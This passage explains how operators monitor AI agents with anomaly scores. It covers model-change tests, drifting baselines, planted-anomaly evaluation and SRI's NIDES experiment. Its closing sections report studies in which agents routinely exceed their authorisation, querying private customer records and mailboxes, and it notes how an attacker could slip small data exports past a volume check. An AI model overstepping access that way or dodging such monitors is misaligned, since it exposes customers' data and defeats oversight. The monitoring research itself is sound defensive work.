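Haystack, the intrusion-detection system that scored sessions with hand-set weights, had a simpler trend test. As Javitz and Valdes describe it, the test compared the ranks of a feature's values in the last 5 sessions with those in the last 20. This essentially detects a change in the median, so if an agent starts to produce both very short and very long runs, the median may stay the same and the test would miss the change.

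### When a hosted model changes without notice

Most companies rent their language model through a provider's API (the interface their software calls), and the model behind it can change while its name stays the same. In 2025, modified system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, reached users of Grok on X three times. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A baseline tied to the version number would not have reset in either case. *Recursive Governance* points out that a provider's release isn't a change event inside the customer's company, so the customer's own change control won't catch it.

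The ticket agent's features would reveal a large change of this sort, but the operators couldn't easily tell it from a change in the tickets. A better method is to record the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, collect new answers to the same prompts later, and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. From these counts it calculates:

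D = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles an old one as much as the old ones resemble each other, and D is close to zero. To test whether D is unusually large, the operators can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the observed one.

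With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for two alterations, quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money) and a hidden watermark in the text. It detected quantisation much less often when the precision fell only slightly. In a separate experiment it detected a model that had received extra training on computer code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate what will change when they choose the fixed prompts. Gao and colleagues also compared Llama models at 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) with the weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 differed.

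*agentnorm* includes a smaller test that needs one old and one new answer per prompt and compares their length and their three-letter sequences. Its developers tried it on recorded answers from different models. At the 5 per cent level, it distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Amazon's Nova Lite in 47 per cent of trials with 10 prompts, 96 per cent with 20 and all trials with 50. Five prompts are too few to detect any change at that level. The test swaps the old and new answers within each prompt, which gives only 16 distinct arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, above the 5 per cent threshold.

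The developers also compared one model with itself after changing the system that retrieved documents for it. The test reported a difference in at most 2 per cent of trials. This low rate is reassuring if the test is meant to detect changes to the model, but it also means the test would rarely alert a company that had changed its retrieval system by mistake.

Tests on full answers become expensive if they run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, which sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the probabilities that the model assigned to its top candidates. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The cheaper test was also better at telling changed from unchanged models on altered copies of five small models,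 with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.670. Its main limitation is that only 23 per cent of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned probabilities.

They then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. They found about 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real. The method can also react to new hardware or software that runs the same model, so some of the changes may have had no noticeable effect on users.

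*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It finds prompts for which the model is nearly tied between two first tokens by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie, so the answers shift sharply when operators repeat these prompts later. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

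*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the provider and ranks it among several from a trusted copy of the model. This can show from the first day whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. The test requires a copy, so it works for models with public weights. For a closed model, operators can only compare current answers with those they recorded earlier.

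### Deciding whether a change is legitimate

None of these tests shows that a change is legitimate. CUSUM would respond the same way to a better model that makes three extra checks as to a hijacked agent that makes three extra exports. To tell them apart, operators need deployment records or someone to read the traces. AWS advises teams to show anomalies and deployments together on their dashboards, which often lets them identify the cause quickly. A release on the same day is strong evidence of the cause, but the release may contain a fault. If there was no release, the fixed-prompt test can suggest whether the provider changed the model.

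These tests can also be too sensitive to be useful on their own. The method based on token probabilities can detect a single step of extra training, which might make no difference to any customer. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures something closer to what operators care about. It runs two versions of a system on the same stored requests and calculates the share on which they choose a different type of outcome:

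D = share of requests on which version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. Changes in outcome give the operators a list of requests to inspect. A change isn't necessarily a failure, since the new version may be right where the old one was wrong. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when its category stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. It also recommends testing each update on new requests that differ from the stored ones.

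Because agents vary from run to run, the operators should first measure how often two runs of the old version produce different outcomes. Suppose they replay 200 old tickets, and the old and new versions reach different outcomes on 24 of them. If two replays of the old version differ on 10 tickets, much of the difference between versions is ordinary variation. The 24 tickets are still worth reading, which takes an afternoon at most.

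*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) builds human judgement into a repeated update. The system monitors coding agents for drift away from a user's instructions by scoring the user's prompts rather than the agent's runs. It compares each prompt with short example sentences of good and bad practice, called anchors, and raises an alert if the prompt resembles the bad ones too closely.

Users mark alerts as correct or false. An update then multiplies the weight of a bad-practice anchor by 0.7 for every false alert it caused and by 1.1 for every correct one. The weight starts at 1 and must stay between 0.05 and 2. It takes four correct alerts to offset one false alert, and nine false alerts in a row reduce the starting weight to the minimum. Prompts behind false alerts become new examples of good practice, and those behind correct alerts become new examples of bad practice.

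Before an update takes effect, the system scores a fixed set of 100 labelled prompts with both the old and the proposed anchors. It accepts the proposal if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal. This check is the most useful part of the design for other monitors. The ticket agent's operators could score a stored set of known runs with the proposed baseline, and reject it if run A no longer raised an alert or the false-positive rate went up.

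Wang's version of the check is fragile, though. The set contains 50 prompts of each kind, which makes 2,500 pairs, so a gain of 0.005 means putting 13 more pairs in the right order. A single prompt can produce that gain by moving past 13 prompts of the other kind. Wang also used errors on these same prompts to write some of the anchors, so the reported AUROC of 0.92 is optimistic. The abstract gives 0.83 on held-out prompts, but the section on that test lists the figures as forthcoming. Wang did not measure whether repeated updates improve the system over months of real use.

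### Safeguards against slow unwanted change

A baseline that updates itself can absorb a slow unwanted change in the same way as a legitimate one.

The most important safeguard is a fixed reference baseline. When the operators approve a version of the agent, they save a copy of its baseline that they never update. They continue to score runs against the updating baseline, but once a week they measure how far it has moved from the saved copy. In the upgrade example, the alert rate had returned to 0.13 per cent after 30 days, so a dashboard of alerts would have looked normal. By then the updating mean was 7.5 calls, 0.75 standard deviations above the reference of 6, which is easy to see. Sharif's second baseline, which covers 90 days, serves a similar purpose but still moves with the agent, whereas comparison with a fixed copy can reveal even a change that took a year.

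The comparison should cover each feature separately and the correlations between features. If the baseline has moved far, a person should read a sample of recent traces and then either approve a new reference or look for the cause.

It also helps to limit each update, for example by capping the value that a single run contributes. Kausar and colleagues' system caps deviations at 6 standard deviations in the risk score, but according to their formula the uncapped value still enters the mean. With their smoothing factor, one run of 60 calls would raise the ticket agent's mean from 6 to 10.3. If the operators replaced every value above 12 with 12 before updating, the same run would raise it to only 6.5.

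A team can also limit how far the baseline moves in a week without approval. The limit has to be larger than sampling noise. With 140 runs a week and a standard deviation of 2, the weekly mean varies by about 0.17 calls by chance. Approved releases need an exemption, because with a limit of 0.2 calls a week the baseline would take 15 weeks to follow the upgrade.

The same idea applies to a threshold that adapts to feedback. Kausar and colleagues give each simulated employee a trust score, which rises by 0.05 after a confirmed false alarm and falls by 0.18 after a confirmed true one. A higher score raises the threshold for the next alert. Trust must stay between 0.10 and 0.95, so the threshold for ordinary staff stays between 3.52 and 4.54, however many alerts turn out to be false.

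The operators can also delay adding recent runs to the baseline. NIDES added each day's behaviour to the profile that same night, and Javitz and Valdes note that activity tends to look normal once it is in the profile. If the operators wait two weeks before adding the ticket agent's runs, they have time to investigate alerts and remove only the runs they confirm as harmful, rather than every run that raised an alert.

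A delay keeps the baseline two weeks behind every legitimate change, so it works best with a reset at each release. The delay also requires operators to keep each run's values for at least two weeks. Once an aged baseline has merged a run into its totals, operators can remove that run only if they still have its values and date.

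## Testing whether the score detects abnormal runs

A calibrated threshold and a current baseline limit false alerts, but neither shows that the ticket agent's score would detect a real problem. To measure that, the operators need abnormal runs, and they probably have very few. The usual solution is to alter copies of normal runs and count how many raise an alert. This test is useful, although it measures detection only of the kinds of alteration somebody thought of.

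### A test procedure

The operators first divide their runs by date. They use the 300 oldest as the baseline, the next 999 to set the threshold, and the following 2,000 for testing. (The ticket agent's figures in this section are again invented.) A random split would make the test too easy, because tickets from one outage would end up in both the baseline and the test set, and the baseline would include runs that happened after some of the test runs. If the operators change a feature or a weight after seeing the test results, they need new test runs, because the old ones have influenced the design.

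The share of unaltered test runs that raise an alert is an estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose 24 of the 2,000 do, which is 1.2 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) is 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, which is consistent with a target of 1 per cent. With 200 test runs and 2 alerts, the interval would be wider, at 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. An agent that handles 20 tickets a day would take 100 days to produce 2,000 runs.

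Next, the operators copy the test runs and plant one anomaly in each copy:

| Planted anomaly | Change to the trace | Sizes to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | Multiply the number of records returned | 3, 10, 30 and 100 times |
| Loop | Repeat one call | 3, 10 and 30 extra calls |
| Skipped work | Delete record lookups | One, half or all of them |
| Wrong customer | Change the customer identifier in an account update | One account |
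| Unfamiliar tool | Insert a call to a tool that no baseline run used | One call |

They report a separate detection rate for each kind and size, all at the same threshold. They separate the sizes because a score that detects hundredfold exports may miss tenfold ones, and the operators want to know roughly how much data could leave unnoticed. Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If all 50 planted exports raise an alert, the true detection rate could still be as low as 93 per cent, and with only 5 exports, all detected, it could be as low as 48 per cent.

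The operators should alter the trace and let the extractors recompute every feature. Editing the feature table directly can produce runs that could never occur, and the Mahalanobis distance is highly sensitive to unusual combinations of features. For example, multiplying the number of records in an average run by 10 raises that feature by 2.5 standard deviations. If nothing else changes, the squared distance is 24, which is above the alert threshold of 19. But if exporting the extra records also takes more calls, tools and tokens, so that all four features rise by 2.5 standard deviations, the squared distance is only 7 and there is no alert. The test should include both versions because an attacker could use either.

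The operators then repeat the test across a version change. In the earlier upgrade example, the new model averaged 9 calls per run. If the planted fault deletes 6 of them, an average of 3 remain. About half of these runs trigger an alert when compared with a clean baseline for the new model, which has a lower limit of 3 calls. If the operators instead use the mixed baseline from 30 days after the upgrade, none can trigger an alert because the lower limit has fallen to 0.

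The operators should therefore measure both rates at several points after a release, for instance with 0, 50 and 300 runs of the new version in the history. Otherwise they could miss a gap like the one in *agentnorm*, which detected none of the bursts planted in runs of unseen versions.

Applying the same test to a simple rule, such as an alert for every run that returns more than 1,000 records, also gives a useful baseline. The score probably isn't worth maintaining unless it clearly beats the rule on at least one anomaly that matters.

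### Why a single figure misleads

Overall accuracy, the share of runs that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless when harm is rare, because it can favour a detector that catches nothing over one that catches most harmful runs. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.99 per cent accurate. The score from the threshold section, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, is only 99 per cent accurate.

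The area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC) doesn't depend on how common harm is, but it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent will never use the other 99 per cent of that range.

One hypothetical detector gives every abnormal run a moderately raised score, on average 1.81 standard deviations higher than a normal run's. Another gives 60 per cent of abnormal runs a higher score than any normal run but can't distinguish the rest from normal runs.

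| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Detection at a 1% false-positive rate | 30% | 60% |
| Detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 10% | 60% |

The detector with the lower AUC catches twice as many abnormal runs at a 1 per cent false-positive rate and six times as many at 0.1 per cent. Its 60 per cent detection rate still needs to be broken down by kind of attack, because it could mean that the detector has a 60 per cent chance of catching any given attack, or that it always catches some kinds and almost never catches others. In the second case, the operators can respond, for example by writing a rule for the kinds the score misses.

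An average over several kinds of anomaly also depends on which kinds the tester included. The operational features in LumiMAS detected 79 per cent of failures on average, but the rate ranged from 58 per cent for one attack to 100 per cent for another.

### SRI's experiment with programs

SRI followed much of this procedure in its Safeguard project, which profiled computer programs instead of users. *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) describes the experiment in enough detail to show how it produced its main result of 101 detections in 130 attempts.

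The data covered about three months of 1993. Each record summarised one complete use of a program, so it resembled an agent's run more than a single tool call. SRI built its profiles from 72,115 records and measured false positives on another 20,722. On the training data, the false-positive rates were close to their targets of 1 and 0.1 per cent for the two alert levels, except for programs with too few records. On the held-out records, the rates for several programs were far above the targets. One part of a compiler changed its behaviour partway through the test fortnight, and the company that supplied the data couldn't explain why.

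However, the test fortnight fell in the middle of the training period, so the profiles already included behaviour from the weeks after it. SRI also tried three configurations on the same data and used the results of each to adjust the next, which probably makes the final figures somewhat optimistic.

Only 30 of the 288 programs had enough data for a profile. SRI required roughly 200 training records, 30 days of activity and 100 test records. It then excluded four of these programs from the detection test because they raised too many false alerts. The main result therefore applies to 26 programs, which were among the busiest and most predictable.

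To test detection, SRI took five records from two resource-intensive programs and inserted each one, under a false name, into the records of all 26 programs, making 130 attempts. One of the two programs supplied a single record, which all 26 profiles flagged. The other supplied four, which raised an alert in 75 of 104 attempts, but in only 37 at the stricter threshold of 0.1 per cent.

An exact confidence interval for 101 out of 130 is about 70 to 85 per cent, but this assumes the attempts were independent, and SRI had only five different records. Anderson and colleagues warn that five are too few for definitive conclusions and recommend 50 from each impostor program. Because SRI had planted the records, it also dropped four measures of how often a program ran, which would have reacted to where the records were inserted and not just to what was in them.

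To get more impostors, SRI ran the records of each of the 26 programs through the profiles of the other 25. According to the report's conclusions, 16 of the 26 profiles flagged at least half of the other programs' records at the stricter threshold. But according to the chapter on this experiment, SRI recorded the rates at the 1 per cent threshold, so the conclusions may overstate the result. Most programs could also pass for at least one other program.

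Detection often depended on which program impersonated which. The profile of a program called getfullnm flagged nearly every record from rsh, which runs commands on another computer. The profile of rsh flagged no records from getfullnm, apparently because everything getfullnm did was within the range of what rsh normally did.

#### Why variable programs made weak profiles

The profiles of grep, a text search tool, and vi, a text editor, were the worst at detecting impostors. Both programs behave very differently from one use to the next because people run them on files of all sizes.

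This weakened the grep profile in two ways, the first of which affected individual features. NIDES sorted the amount of data that a program read and wrote into 16 ranges. Ten of these were rare for grep, but together they accounted for about 8 per cent of its uses, so it was not unusual for a value to fall in one of them. Three of the four records from the first impostor did so and got an S-value of only about 2.5 for this feature, out of a maximum of 4.

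The second weakness was grep's high threshold. NIDES set each program's threshold from that program's own past scores, and grep's normal records often had high scores. The fourth impostor record had S-values above 3.5 on four features but produced only a lower-level alert. The profile of latex, a typesetting program with much steadier behaviour, flagged all four records, each of which had S-values above 3.5 on four to eight features.

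The same thing happens with agents. If the number of tool calls an agent makes per run has a standard deviation of 2, an attack that adds about 4.7 calls to a typical run has an even chance of being detected at a 1 per cent false-positive rate (assuming a normal distribution and alerts only for high counts). With a standard deviation of 5, the attack would have to add about 11.6 calls to be detected as often. A general-purpose assistant probably has more in common with grep than with latex, so its score is likely to be weaker unless its operators can separate its work into steadier types of task.

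#### Why group profiles were less sensitive

SRI also built shared profiles for three groups of programs. Two groups contained programs that looked alike in NIDES's analysis, and the third contained six programs with related functions, such as displaying and sorting files.

A shared profile accepts whatever any member normally does, so an impostor has more ways to look normal. The effect was weak for the two groups chosen by behaviour, though their members' own profiles were already permissive. When SRI tested the group chosen by function with other programs' records, the shared profile was significantly less sensitive than the members' own profiles. Busy members also dominated the shared profile. In that group, `more` supplied about five times as much data as `man`, and `man` raised many false alerts while the rate for the whole group stayed about right.

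Only 33 of 650 possible pairings of programs passed even a generous test of similarity, and the most similar programs mostly had unrelated functions. Anderson and colleagues concluded that grouping was generally undesirable. That seems too strong for agents with no history of their own, which may otherwise have no baseline at all. But the results do support choosing peer groups by comparing traces, because two agents that both do "customer support" may have little else in common.

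### Planted anomalies in agentnorm

The developers of agentnorm ran a test much closer to the procedure above. They generated 8,000 runs by three artificial agents and held out 2,400 of them. They then planted one anomaly at a time in each held-out run and calculated exact intervals for the detection rates. At a false-positive budget of 1 per cent, the results were:

| Planted anomaly | Detection rate | 95% interval |
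|---|---|---|
| A tool the agent had never used | 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
| Access to another customer's data | 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
| The same call 10 times in a row | 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% | 67.4% to 71.1% |
| One result 10 times its usual size | 4.8% | 4.0% to 5.8% |

The first two rows are unsurprising, because the detector checks directly for tools that are missing from the agent's history, provided the agent has a history. The last two rows are the most informative, because they show how large an export has to be before the detector is likely to catch it. A result 30 times its usual size raised an alert in 26.1 per cent of runs.

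The ticket agent's score would behave similarly if its threshold for data volume were as high as agentnorm's, at 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The base-10 logarithms of the agent's record counts have a standard deviation of 0.4. A hundredfold increase adds 2 to the logarithm, or 5 standard deviations, and would put 69 per cent of runs over the threshold. A tenfold increase adds 2.5 standard deviations and would put 2 per cent over. If the operators could use a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations, which 1 per cent of normal runs would exceed if the logarithms were normally distributed, they would detect 57 per cent of tenfold increases.

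Even when the false-alarm limit was raised to 20 per cent, agentnorm caught only 30.7 per cent of tenfold results. Few operators could tolerate that many false alarms, but detection at such rates would still raise the AUC.

The average for the same detector also depends on which results are included. It is 94 per cent across the first four rows and the earlier result for extra copies of normal calls (98.7 per cent), but falls to 81 per cent if the tenfold result replaces the hundredfold one.

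An earlier test, on 4,000 normal and 200 abnormal runs, was less useful. Every abnormal run raised an alert, even when the developers varied the false-positive budget tenfold and another setting 64-fold. They took this as a sign that the test was too easy, since none of the generated attacks was near the threshold. Their reading is sensible and applies to other published results, because a detection rate of 100 per cent is most convincing when the same test includes smaller anomalies that the detector misses.

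The main limitation of the later test is that the developers invented both the normal runs and the anomalies. They describe its results as an upper bound on performance against an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows about the volume check could take ten times the usual data per call and would probably go unnoticed, at least until the number of calls became unusual.

### Tests on real agent traffic

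No public test from 2026 appears to report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of a deviation score on a large amount of real agent traffic. Agentnorm's validation on real traffic covers tens of runs from one deployment. The tests of LumiMAS and TraceAegis mostly used runs and failures that the researchers generated.

There is still little research on detecting abnormal agent runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agents' execution records published between 2024 and August 2026. Only nine cover anomaly detection. Six mainly have a language model judge the trace in context. The other three calculate explicit signals from the trace, but one of them looks for repeated cycles within a run and doesn't learn what is normal from past runs.

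Suitable data is also scarce. *TrajAD* (2026) says that researchers lack data sets that contrast normal traces with anomalous ones, and introduces its own, TrajBench. Companies have such traces, but these contain customers' data, and companies have little reason to publish runs in which their agents misbehaved.

*TraceDance* (2026) comes closest to a solution. It builds tests from the traces of deployed agents. A user describes an undesirable behaviour in ordinary language, a program searches the traces for possible examples, and a language model reads only those to confirm which show the behaviour. Having a person or a model read every trace would be too expensive.

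*TraceDance* evaluates agents rather than deviation scores, but operators could use its method to collect real abnormal runs for testing a score. The collection would contain only behaviours somebody had thought to describe, and only the examples the search had found. If the search used the same features as the score, it would miss many of the runs that the score misses, so the measured detection rate would be too high.

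Until better evidence appears, the ticket agent's operators can test the score on their own traffic before relying on it. For several weeks they could record scores without sending alerts, then read the 50 highest-scoring traces and 50 chosen at random. The highest-scoring traces would show what most alerts will be about, and the random ones might show problems that the score misses.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

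Even a perfect test of this kind measures how well the score detects unusual runs, but operators care about harmful ones. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a similar criticism of network intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detection in practice, despite years of research.

Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things it has never seen. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. Those examples never cover all normal activity, so the detector will treat some normal activity as suspicious too. For the ticket agent, this could be the first ticket in Portuguese or the first customer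 with 400 orders.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what operators need to know. A detector can flag activity that differs from the past, but operators have to decide whether it is an attack, which depends on what their organisation allows. A better distance formula would not show why run A retrieved 3,000 records, because the features don't include the reason.

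They were also concerned about the consequences of errors, the great variability of network traffic and the difficulty of sound evaluation, all of which apply to agents. They advised researchers to define narrowly what they wanted to detect and to find out why a detector succeeds or fails, instead of just reporting its rates. The planted anomalies in the procedure above partly follow that advice, since each one represents a specific problem that operators would want to know about.

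#### Harm that is part of the routine

The reverse problem, that a run can be harmful and completely typical, is harder to deal with. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this might happen. It examines agents that exceed their authority without any attacker, because extra access seems useful. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact details it needs, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox. Cao and colleagues call this authorization drift, though it happens within a single run and is unrelated to slow change in a baseline.

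One study created 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. Across 13 models, agents broke the rules in 3 to 61 per cent of runs. The most capable models had rates between 43 and 61 per cent, while the model with the lowest rate rarely completed its tasks. The most common violation was collecting more data than the agent was authorised to see.

The most important finding for a baseline is that the same tasks repeatedly led to overstepping. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. For the three models with rates above 50 per cent, a task that produced a violation at least once did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average.

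Cao and colleagues didn't test deviation scores, so this paragraph is an inference from their results. If an agent exceeds its authority in most of its runs on some kind of task, and its operators build the baseline from those runs, that behaviour will count as normal. Suppose the ticket agent unnecessarily reads a second customer's record in 85 per cent of billing disputes. A run that does this has a surprisal of only 0.23 bits, compared with 2.7 bits for a run that stays within its authority, so the better-behaved run looks more suspicious on this feature.

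Robust statistics don't help here, because most of the runs are bad. A fixed reference baseline doesn't help either if the agent behaved this way from the start. Changing the model might expose the problem, because the models in the study differed so much, but only if the operators compare the two versions before resetting the baseline.

As Cao and colleagues note, the study is a stress test, not an estimate of how common this is in practice. Its environments are simulated, and every task contains a temptation by design. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent of them, which suggests that some violations were hard to avoid. But in 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without a violation. Some real agents probably have habits of this kind, especially if they have broad access and nobody has read their traces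 closely.

#### What the score is for

The usual reply to these objections is that a deviation score only selects runs for a person to review and works alongside permission rules. This answers the first objection fairly well, because the score makes review far more productive even though most of the runs it selects are harmless. In the earlier example, with one harmful run among 10,000 a day, nearly all of the roughly 100 daily alerts were false. A reviewer who read every alert would still have a 90 per cent chance of finding the harmful run, if the score's detection rate really is 90 per cent, compared with a 1 per cent chance for a reviewer who read 100 traces chosen at random.

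The reply works less well for routine harm, because the score will never flag it. Permission rules have to catch this harm instead. A rule that compares the customer on the ticket with the owner of each record needs no history, so it gives the same result however often the agent has broken it before.

In a real case, Agentnorm found that an agent on its developers' own platform, working for one customer, had returned another customer's data. The language model could set the parameter that determined whose data it retrieved. The proper fix for such a fault is to prevent the model from setting that parameter.

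Rules catch only what somebody has thought to forbid, so operators should also read some low-scoring runs. A random sample is very good for finding frequent misbehaviour, though it will probably miss an attack that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the ticket agent oversteps in 85 per cent of billing disputes, ten traces chosen at random from those disputes will almost certainly include several examples. The reviewer will recognise them only if the operators have written down which records a billing dispute requires.
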